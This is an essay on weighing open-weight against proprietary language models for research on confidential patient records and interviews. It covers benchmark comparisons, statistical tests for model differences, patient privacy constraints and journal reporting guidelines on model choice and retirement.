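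Both comparisons were between models of different ages. The first compared an open-weight model from 2024 with a proprietary one from 2023, and the second compared the same open-weight model with proprietary ones from 2025. A year makes a big difference here. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 of the journal's cases into exercises in which the model has to request each test result. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 49.3% of them, and o3, released about a year later, solved 78.6%.

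Open-weight models have since improved too. In *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the diagnosis from a list in 207 cases from Eurorad, a public library of radiology cases. They used only cases that appeared after the models' training data ended.

| Model | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (proprietary) | 91.8% |
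| GPT-5.1 (proprietary) | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, fine-tuned by the team | 87.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.5% |
| GPT-5-mini (proprietary) | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 84.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.6% |

Gemma, which a hospital can run on one machine, got 11 fewer cases right than Gemini. The fine-tuned Qwen got three fewer than GPT-5.1. That comparison favours Qwen somewhat, since the team trained it for the task and used GPT-5.1 without further training, but a hospital could also train Qwen this way. Munim and colleagues argue that such models are accurate enough to support doctors in practice without sending patients' data outside the hospital.

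The gap can still be large for unusual conditions. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 identified 27 of 40 diseases, while ChatGPT-5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each identified 36. But in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o each scored 30 out of 47. Diagnosing rare diseases may depend more on obscure facts that only some models learned in training. None of these studies includes the leading open or proprietary models of late 2026.

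The finding that an open-weight model can match GPT-4 still stands, but it is no longer a reason to think that the best open-weight model matches the best proprietary one. A hospital with a local model can still improve its performance without sending data out. Nori and colleagues had a single model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argued against the favoured diagnosis. This raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies and helped the weaker models most.

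### Errors that could hurt a patient

Two models can get similar scores even when one makes much more serious mistakes. *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* (Proff, Salam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Bonn in which three models rewrote 60 radiology reports in plain language for patients. Twenty-one people without medical training rated how understandable the reports were on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's versions averaged 4.4, those by Llama 3 70B, which ran on the hospital's own servers, averaged 4.3, and the original reports averaged 1.5.

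Two radiologists then looked for errors that could harm a patient, such as calling a cancer that had spread to the liver a cancer that had started there. They found one in five of Llama's 60 reports and in six from another open-weight model, Mixtral, but in none of GPT-4o's. The lay readers could hardly have noticed, because a wrong explanation can be just as clear as a right one. (Sixty reports are also too few to call GPT-4o safe. If it made such an error in one report in twenty, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 60 without one.)

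Proff and colleagues nevertheless see strong potential in the local Llama, provided that a radiologist checks what it writes. They accept more errors in exchange for privacy. This makes sense if the radiologist really reads every report, though checking uses up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

### 372 right against 380

Suppose the psychiatrist gets permission to try both models on 400 notes. Two colleagues have already labelled each note by whether the patient stopped taking the antidepressant because of side effects. The local model's labels match theirs on 372 notes (93%), and the proprietary model's match on 380 (95%).

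| | Proprietary model right | Proprietary model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Local model right** | 360 | 12 |
| **Local model wrong** | 20 | 8 |

On 368 notes the models were both right or both wrong, so these notes can't tell her which is better. McNemar's test, the usual one for two methods tried on the same items, looks only at the other 32. If the models were equally good, each should win about half of these. The proprietary model won 20 and the local one 12, which gives

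(20 − 12)² / (20 + 12) = 64 / 32 = 2.0

Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 16% of the time (p ≈ 0.16). An exact version of the test gives about 22%. Both figures are well above the conventional 5% threshold, so the sample doesn't show that either model is better.

She also can't conclude that the models are equally good, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.8 points in favour of the local model to 4.8 points in favour of the proprietary one. If the true gap is two points and the models keep disagreeing on 8% of notes, she would need about 1,570 labelled notes for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Reading them at two minutes each would take about 52 hours.

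A lopsided result can reach statistical significance with far fewer disagreements between models. In the study of rare orthopaedic diseases, DeepSeek did worse than each of its rivals with p = 0.004, the value the exact test gives when nine disagreements all go the same way. The Bonn result is less secure, because five harmful errors against none gives p = 0.06 on the exact test, while Proff and colleagues reported 0.025 from a different test.

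If the two-point gap is real, the local model would mislabel about 1,400 of the 20,000 notes and the proprietary one about 1,000. The gap matters less when the psychiatrist wants to know how common side effects are as a reason for stopping, because many of the errors cancel out. If the true figure is 30%, and each model is equally accurate on notes with and without the label, the local model's estimate would be 32.8% and the proprietary model's 32.0%.

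She can correct both figures with her 400 labelled notes, as the political scientist did with her speeches. The margin of error is then about 2.6 points with the local model and 2.2 with the proprietary one. Labelling another 160 notes would reduce the local model's margin to 2.2 and take her between five and six hours. It would be hard to justify sending 20,000 psychiatric notes to a company to save that time.

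The same gap would matter more if somebody acted on each label. Suppose the hospital wants to find notes that mention plans for suicide, so that a nurse can phone the patient. If there are 200 such notes, a model that finds 93% of them misses 14, and one that finds 95% misses 10. Correcting an average for the model's errors would not help the four extra people the first model missed. Even then, the hospital might do better to have the local model flag every doubtful note and pay somebody to read them.

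### Testing on records that can't leave

The psychiatrist had to send 400 notes to the proprietary model to fill in that table. If her data agreement forbids sending them, she can't find out how much accuracy she loses by complying.

She can still use the local model's results alone to limit how large the gap could be. It got 28 of the 400 notes wrong, so no other model could beat it by more than seven percentage points on this sample. She can read those 28 notes in about an hour. If half are so ambiguous that her two colleagues disagreed about them, a better model would probably gain only three or four points. She has three options for estimating the actual gap, but each leaves something out.

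The most direct evidence comes from using a company's model under contract, on a sample of records with identifying details removed. Grothey and colleagues had patients' signed consent to transfers outside the European Union, and sent OpenAI only anonymised text. In Heidelberg, the ethics board waived individual consent because the reports no longer identified anyone. *Influence of structured output constraints* calls it "practically near-impossible" to process protected health information on companies' servers, particularly for European institutions, because the companies don't offer suitable agreements at scale. That may be fair for identifiable records in everyday care, but it is too pessimistic about research on records that no longer identify patients.

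However, a cleaned sample can't show how the model handles the notes that were too revealing to send. If the psychiatrist leaves out the island pharmacist and everyone else with an unusual story, her 400 notes are no longer a random sample, and the ones she left out may well be the longest and hardest. Removing dates can also make some questions impossible to answer, such as whether a patient stopped the drug before or after the headaches began.

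**Invented records.** Two radiologists invented the 60 reports in the Bonn study, so the team could send them anywhere without ethics board approval. Invented records are good for finding out whether a model can do the task at all and what its worst mistakes look like. They are much less useful for measuring a two-point gap, because real records are messier. In Heidelberg, the rule-based program failed mostly where doctors had edited the template's wording or added their own remarks, and someone inventing a report is unlikely to think of all the ways colleagues do this. Having a language model write the records is quicker, but that model may then do unusually well at reading them because the prose is its own.

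Anyone can test a model on public patient records, and others can repeat the test, but the model's training data may already include those records. In *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 1,933 public Eurorad cases and then on 60 brain scans from their own hospital in Munich that had never been public.

| Model | Public cases | Private cases |
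|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (proprietary) | 79.6% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 73.2% | 71.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 47.8% | 31.7% |

The gap between the top two barely changed, which suggests that public cases can be a fair guide to it. But Llama 2 scored 16 points lower on the private cases, perhaps because its training data included some of the public ones or because the brain scans were harder for it. The private scores are also rough, since they come from only 60 scans. Kim and colleagues point out that doctors who write up a case for Eurorad already know the diagnosis, so they may emphasise the details that give it away. A psychiatrist writing a note at the end of a busy clinic does not choose details that way.

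Another weakness is that Kim and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to grade the answers, including its own. Its grades matched radiologists' on 123 of 140 answers. The team widened its margins of error to allow for grading mistakes, but this doesn't remove any bias towards its own answers.

### The order in which to ask

The psychiatrist is safer finding out which models she may use before looking for the best one among them, because she can't take back a note once she has sent it.

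1. **Who may see the records?** If the consent form or the data owner rules out outside companies, proprietary models are out, however accurate they are.
2. **How accurate do the labels have to be?** She should settle this before she sees any scores, by working out how large an error would change her conclusion.
3. **Does a local model reach that level on her own labelled notes?** If it does, she can stop here. She doesn't need to know whether another model would score two points higher.
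4. **If it doesn't, can she improve it?** She has the same options as the political scientist, such as a clearer instruction or a larger open-weight model, and she can also let simple rules handle the easy notes.
5. **Is there good reason to expect a proprietary model to do much better?** Public and invented records can give a rough answer without exposing anyone.
6. **Does a contract cover these particular records?** If so, she can test the proprietary model on a small sample, and send the rest only if the gain is worth it.

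Nothing leaves the hospital until the sixth step. The order also fits the advice of Stoltz and colleagues to start with small, open models.

At the last step, she should also consider whether other people can check the result. Outsiders can't re-run a study of confidential notes without access to them, whichever model she used. But open weights can be copied to wherever the data is held, so an auditor with permission to enter the hospital's system can run the same model on the same notes, and a hospital in another country can try it on its own patients' notes without signing a contract. *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, on extracting information from clinical text, lists complete audit trails and the freedom to look for bias among the advantages of local models. With a proprietary model, each new hospital needs its own agreement, and the provider must still be running the same version.

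### Interviews with nurses

A sociologist has interviewed 45 nurses about mistakes they saw colleagues make and didn't report. The consent form promised that only the research team would read the transcripts. She wants a model to mark every passage in which a nurse gives a reason for not reporting a mistake.

The researcher should use a local model or none. A contract that stops the provider from keeping the transcripts wouldn't keep her promise, which was about who receives them, because the provider still would. She could ask the nurses for new consent, but some will have changed jobs, and the most worried are likely to refuse. Removing names wouldn't do much to hide their identities either, since a manager might recognise the ward and the incident from a single paragraph.

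A local model is practical here because the job is small. If each interview is about 12,000 tokens, all 45 total 540,000, and a laptop that processes 300 tokens a second would finish them in half an hour. Writing out the passages would add some time.

The model's clinical scores are a poor guide to how well it will do on interviews. A pathology report states the number of lymph nodes, but when a nurse says that the ward was short-staffed, a reader has to judge whether she is explaining why she kept quiet or just describing the night. The sociologist should therefore mark ten interviews by hand first and compare her results with the model's. If the model misses a third of the passages she found, she can do without it. She has to read all 45 interviews anyway, so a more accurate proprietary model would save her less time than it would save somebody with 20,000 notes.

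### Patients with a rare bone disease

A group of clinical geneticists has 600 patients with undiagnosed bone disorders. The geneticists want a model to read a summary of each case and suggest a diagnosis, which they will confirm or reject with a genetic test. The patients have agreed in writing that a company may process their summaries under a contract that forbids it to keep or train on them, and the hospital has such a contract.

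The team first tests models on 40 unpublished cases that it has already solved. The best local model it can run names the right disease in 27 of them, and a proprietary model names it correctly in 36. Clearer instructions and a larger open-weight model don't help much. These are the scores from the study of rare orthopaedic diseases. If they held for all 600 patients, the proprietary model would name the right disease for 540 and the local one for 405.

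Using the proprietary model is defensible here. The difference between the models is 135 people who might otherwise wait years for a diagnosis, and more labelling by hand can't make up for it, because each patient needs their own answer. The patients consented specifically to this use. Other doctors can also check the results without the model, since the result of a genetic test doesn't depend on how the disease was first suggested.

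The team should still send as little as it can. A summary of symptoms and test results may be enough, leaving out the patient's job, home town and family history except where the diagnosis needs them. The team should also keep the 40 solved cases to test local models, and stop sending summaries out once a local model gets about as many right as the external one.

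## What journals and reporting guidelines ask of authors

When the geneticists write up their study, they will have to tell readers which model they used, and a journal may also ask why it wasn't an open one. Several groups have written guidelines on this. Feuerriegel and colleagues published a checklist for behavioural science in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) covers research on how people write and test software. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers for natural language processing conferences what they can reasonably demand. Dong and colleagues and Michaelov and colleagues also propose checklists in their papers for journals and conferences to use.

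None of the five bans proprietary models.

| Rules | Reason for choosing the model | Comparison with an open model | If the authors leave something out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feuerriegel and colleagues | Optional | Optional, with any other model | No stated penalty |
| Baltes and colleagues | Expected if there is no open baseline | Recommended where practical | Usually a request for revision |
| ACL Rolling Review | Expected for every model | Not required | Reviewers should point it out |
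| Dong and colleagues | Not requested | One of three ways to prepare for retirement | Not grounds for rejection |
| Michaelov and colleagues | Required for general claims about a model | Not required | Grounds for rejection |

Michaelov and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that ACL Rolling Review was the only research venue they knew of with a policy on studying closed models. They don't describe a systematic search, and their statement doesn't cover funders. The strictest current prohibitions may come from data owners such as PhysioNet, whose rules exist to protect patients, not to help readers check results.

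### How 80 researchers voted

Feuerriegel and colleagues used a Delphi process, in which experts answer a survey separately, the organisers revise it, and the experts answer again. In the first round, 68 researchers rated 29 possible items on a five-point scale. The organisers then merged or dropped some, leaving 22. In the second round, 80 researchers voted to include or exclude each one, and 14 items received the required majority of more than two-thirds.

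| Item | Votes to include |
|---|---|
| Model name, exact version and date of access | 100% |
| Exact prompts | 98.8% |
| What the model was used for | 97.5% |
| Settings, such as temperature and number of runs | 93.8% |
| System-wide instructions | 87.5% |
| Type of access (API, website or local), and whether requests were separate | 85.0% |
| Whether people validated the output | 85.0% |
| Whether the code is available | 85.0% |
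| Customisation, such as fine-tuning or web search | 83.8% |
| Whether the model remembered earlier sessions | 78.8% |
| Processing of the output afterwards | 77.5% |
| Handling of personal data | 75.0% |
| How far people supervised the model | 73.8% |
| Funding from AI companies and other ties to them | 72.5% |
| *Conversation transcripts* | *66.2%* |
| *Reason for choosing the model* | *53.8%* |
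| *Comparison with other models or methods* | *48.8%* |

The last three rows are among eight items that failed the vote and became optional. The item on transcripts fell one vote short of being required. Only 43 of the 80 voted to require authors to explain their choice of model, although Spirling, one of the organisers, had co-written the demand for explicit justification two years earlier.

Several panel members told the organisers informally that they had voted against items they thought valuable because the items wouldn't apply to every study. That reason makes sense for transcripts, since many studies involve no conversation. It's less convincing for the choice of model, since every study the checklist covers involves one. Some panel members may just have wanted a short checklist.

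The downloadable template, *GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), suggests what an optional justification could cover: the model's performance, what outsiders know about its training, whether others can obtain a copy, and ethical reasons such as keeping sensitive data on a local machine. Cost and ease of use also count as reasons if they outweigh the drawbacks. The template is already out of date on one point. It describes a zero-retention setting as the condition for using MIMIC hospital records with OpenAI's models, but PhysioNet warns in its current rule that even zero retention may not be enough. The organisers plan to review the checklist regularly, perhaps once a year.

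### Two rules about baselines

Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, separate what authors "must" do from what they "should" do. They say authors "should" compare a proprietary model with an open-weight baseline. Authors who include this baseline should also publish enough material for someone else to run it.

The guidelines recommend an open-model baseline rather than require one because some studies can't include it. A researcher who spends a month watching programmers use GitHub Copilot can't ask them to repeat the work with an open model. In that case, the authors should say that the baseline is missing and discuss how this limits their conclusions. They don't need a baseline if the model had only a minor role, such as drafting recruitment emails. Reviewers should accept a convincing argument that a baseline was impractical, and shouldn't hold it against the authors if the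 open model did badly.

Reviewers often ask how ChatGPT would have done. Under ACL Rolling Review's guidelines, this request is reasonable only if it bears directly on what the authors claim. A team doesn't need to test ChatGPT to show that a new training method raises a small open model's score from 62% to 70%. But if the team claims to have built the best translation system available, a reviewer can fairly ask for a comparison with the commercial ones. Authors can report a reviewer who makes an unreasonable demand, and the area chair, who oversees the reviews, decides whether the complaint has merit.

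The two rules are compatible, and both make it easier to publish work based on open models. But ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to look for "unmotivated selection" of models, so authors who use only open models have to explain their choice too.

### Planning for the model's retirement

Dong and colleagues compared their checklist with the one from Feuerriegel and colleagues and with those of three computer science venues. Most of their items had at least a partial counterpart, but none of the four asks whether the provider has scheduled the model's retirement, or what readers can do afterwards. Both questions are among the four items that Dong and colleagues propose for hosted models:

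1. The provider and interface, including any memory, web search or other tools. An open-weight model on somebody else's server counts as hosted too.
2. Whether the provider still runs this version, and its retirement date if there is one.
3. A plan for after retirement. Authors can release the model's answers, name an open-weight substitute and report how well it does, or state that nobody will be able to repeat the experiment exactly.
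4. The number of requests, the amount of text and the approximate cost.

The third item is the most useful, but authors can satisfy it with one sentence admitting that they can't preserve the experiment, which at least warns readers. A better rule would require one of the first two options whenever authors can provide it. The psychiatrist can't publish her model's answers, so an open-weight substitute matters more for her study than for the political scientist's.

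Dong and colleagues filled in the form for a hypothetical study that used a GPT-4o snapshot in April 2026. The snapshot was real, and OpenAI had scheduled it to shut down on 23 October, so a paper submitted in the spring could easily have been published after the model was shut down.

### What agreement with an open model shows

Suppose the political scientist labels her 50,000 speeches with a proprietary model, repeats the work with an open-weight one, and finds that they agree on 92%. Baltes and colleagues recommend reporting agreement of this kind, preferably with a measure that allows for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha:

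α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If each model labels about 30% of the speeches "threat to jobs", the models would disagree by chance on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of them. With 92% agreement, they disagree on 8%, so alpha is 1 − 0.08 / 0.42 = 0.81, just above the 0.8 that researchers usually require of human coders. If each model applied the label to only 5% of speeches, the same 92% agreement would give an alpha of 0.16.

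But a high alpha doesn't mean that the labels are correct. With two possible labels, models that are both wrong about a speech always agree on it, so

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2b

where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of speeches that each model gets wrong, and b is the share that both get wrong. Suppose the proprietary model is wrong on 7% and the open one on 10%.

| | Unrelated errors | Partly shared errors |
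|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 0.7% | 4.5% |
| Agreement | 84.4% | 92% |
| Alpha | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The models are equally accurate in both columns, but only the pair that makes the same mistakes passes the 0.8 threshold. Both models in that pair give the same wrong label to 2,250 speeches. A researcher who tries several open models and reports the one that agrees best with GPT may therefore be picking the one most like GPT, perhaps because it was distilled from GPT.

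Agreement between models is some evidence that their labels are accurate. Baltes and colleagues describe an experiment with ten labelling tasks in which models tended to agree with each other on the tasks where they also agreed with people. Low agreement is a more reliable sign of error than high agreement is of accuracy. If two models labelling speeches disagree on 30% of them, one model must be wrong on at least 15%. Baltes and colleagues therefore call high agreement necessary but not sufficient for replacing human coders, and want researchers to also check a sample against human experts.

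The open baseline is worth having even if the two models share much of their training text. If both find the same gap between the parties, her result doesn't depend on access to one company's product, and colleagues can re-run the open half of the study after the proprietary model is no longer available. But if the models share a bias, both can get the gap wrong in the same direction, and she can detect that only by comparing their results with the human labels.

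An open baseline doesn't rescue a general claim about the proprietary model either, because the credit assignment problem remains.

### Should reviewers reject a paper for this?

Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to insist that authors who draw conclusions from a closed model address the problems this causes and limit their claims accordingly. They consider failure to do so "valid grounds for rejection". The first question on their checklist is whether the paper makes any general claim about how a model behaves. If it does, the next questions are whether the model is stable and available for others to test, and whether the authors know enough about it to support the claim. A model behind an API is usually not stable, so authors need a strong reason for using one, such as studying a product that many people use.

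Dong and colleagues want reviewers to treat the items they propose as reporting requirements, "not grounds for rejection". They are mainly worried about researchers with little money. A reviewer who learns that a team spent $11 on its experiments might decide the work is too small to matter, or ask for a more expensive model. Dong and colleagues say that a reviewer who wants extra experiments should first show that the claim can't be judged without them.

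The two groups mostly have different faults in mind. Suppose a paper claims that language models understand sarcasm, based only on an afternoon of using ChatGPT in a browser. The evidence wouldn't support so broad a claim even if the paper gave the date and version, so a reviewer can reasonably reject the paper unless the authors narrow the claim. But if a doctoral student has validated her labels carefully and forgotten to mention the model's retirement date, the reviewer can ask her to add it.

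Cases are harder when the missing information can't be recovered. All 80 voters wanted authors to report the exact model version, but authors rarely do. An author who didn't record the version may be unable to work it out a year later. She could relabel her validation sample with a version she can name and report how much the results change. Rejecting the paper seems excessive if the results hold up.

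Requiring an open baseline could also disadvantage poorer groups if they had to buy a server to run it. Journals that ask for one should therefore accept hosted models, which are cheap to use, when the data aren't confidential.

ACL Rolling Review allows desk rejection, or rejection without a full review, for flagrant misuse of its existing checklist, such as answering "yes" to every question. If it added the items from Dong and colleagues, a careless author could have a paper rejected over them, against the wishes of Dong and colleagues. The risk seems acceptable, since ACL Rolling Review excuses minor honest mistakes.

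### A sample justification

"We used GPT-5 because it is a state-of-the-art model" isn't an adequate justification, because it doesn't establish whether GPT-5 was better at the study's task or whether a model that others can keep would have been good enough. Michaelov and colleagues say that reported performance alone is generally not a good reason to choose a closed model over an open-weight one.

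The geneticists have a better case. They could write something like this (the retirement dates are real, but the study is invented):

> We used OpenAI's GPT-5 (snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07) to suggest diagnoses for 600 patients. On 40 solved, unpublished cases, it named the right disease in 36. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best open-weight model we could run on the hospital's server, named it in 27, and clearer instructions did not close the gap. All patients consented to this use, and our contract forbids OpenAI from keeping or training on their summaries. We ran GPT-5 through the API from 9 to 13 March 2026, in separate requests without memory or web search. We could not set the temperature, so we ran each summary three times and used the most common answer. The 1,800 requests cost about $40. Genetic tests confirmed GPT-5's suggestion in 522 patients. We also ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on all 600 summaries as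 an open baseline. It named the confirmed disease in 391 of those 522 patients, and we confirmed its suggestion in 9 of the other 78. On 11 June OpenAI announced that it would retire this snapshot on 11 December 2026, after which outsiders cannot repeat the GPT-5 runs. Our prompts and code are public. The hospital has archived the DeepSeek weights and every answer from both models, and approved researchers can apply to use them with the summaries.

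The team checked the open baseline against genetic tests, so it doesn't matter here whether the two models make the same mistakes. They also tested DeepSeek's suggestions for the other 78 patients. Otherwise, every confirmed diagnosis would have started as a suggestion from GPT-5, and the comparison would have favoured GPT-5.

Under Michaelov and colleagues' rules, this study hardly needs a justification, because the genetic tests can check each diagnosis. It would need one if the abstract said that GPT-5 is better than open-weight models at diagnosing rare bone diseases, because that is a general claim about a model that nobody outside OpenAI could test after 11 December.
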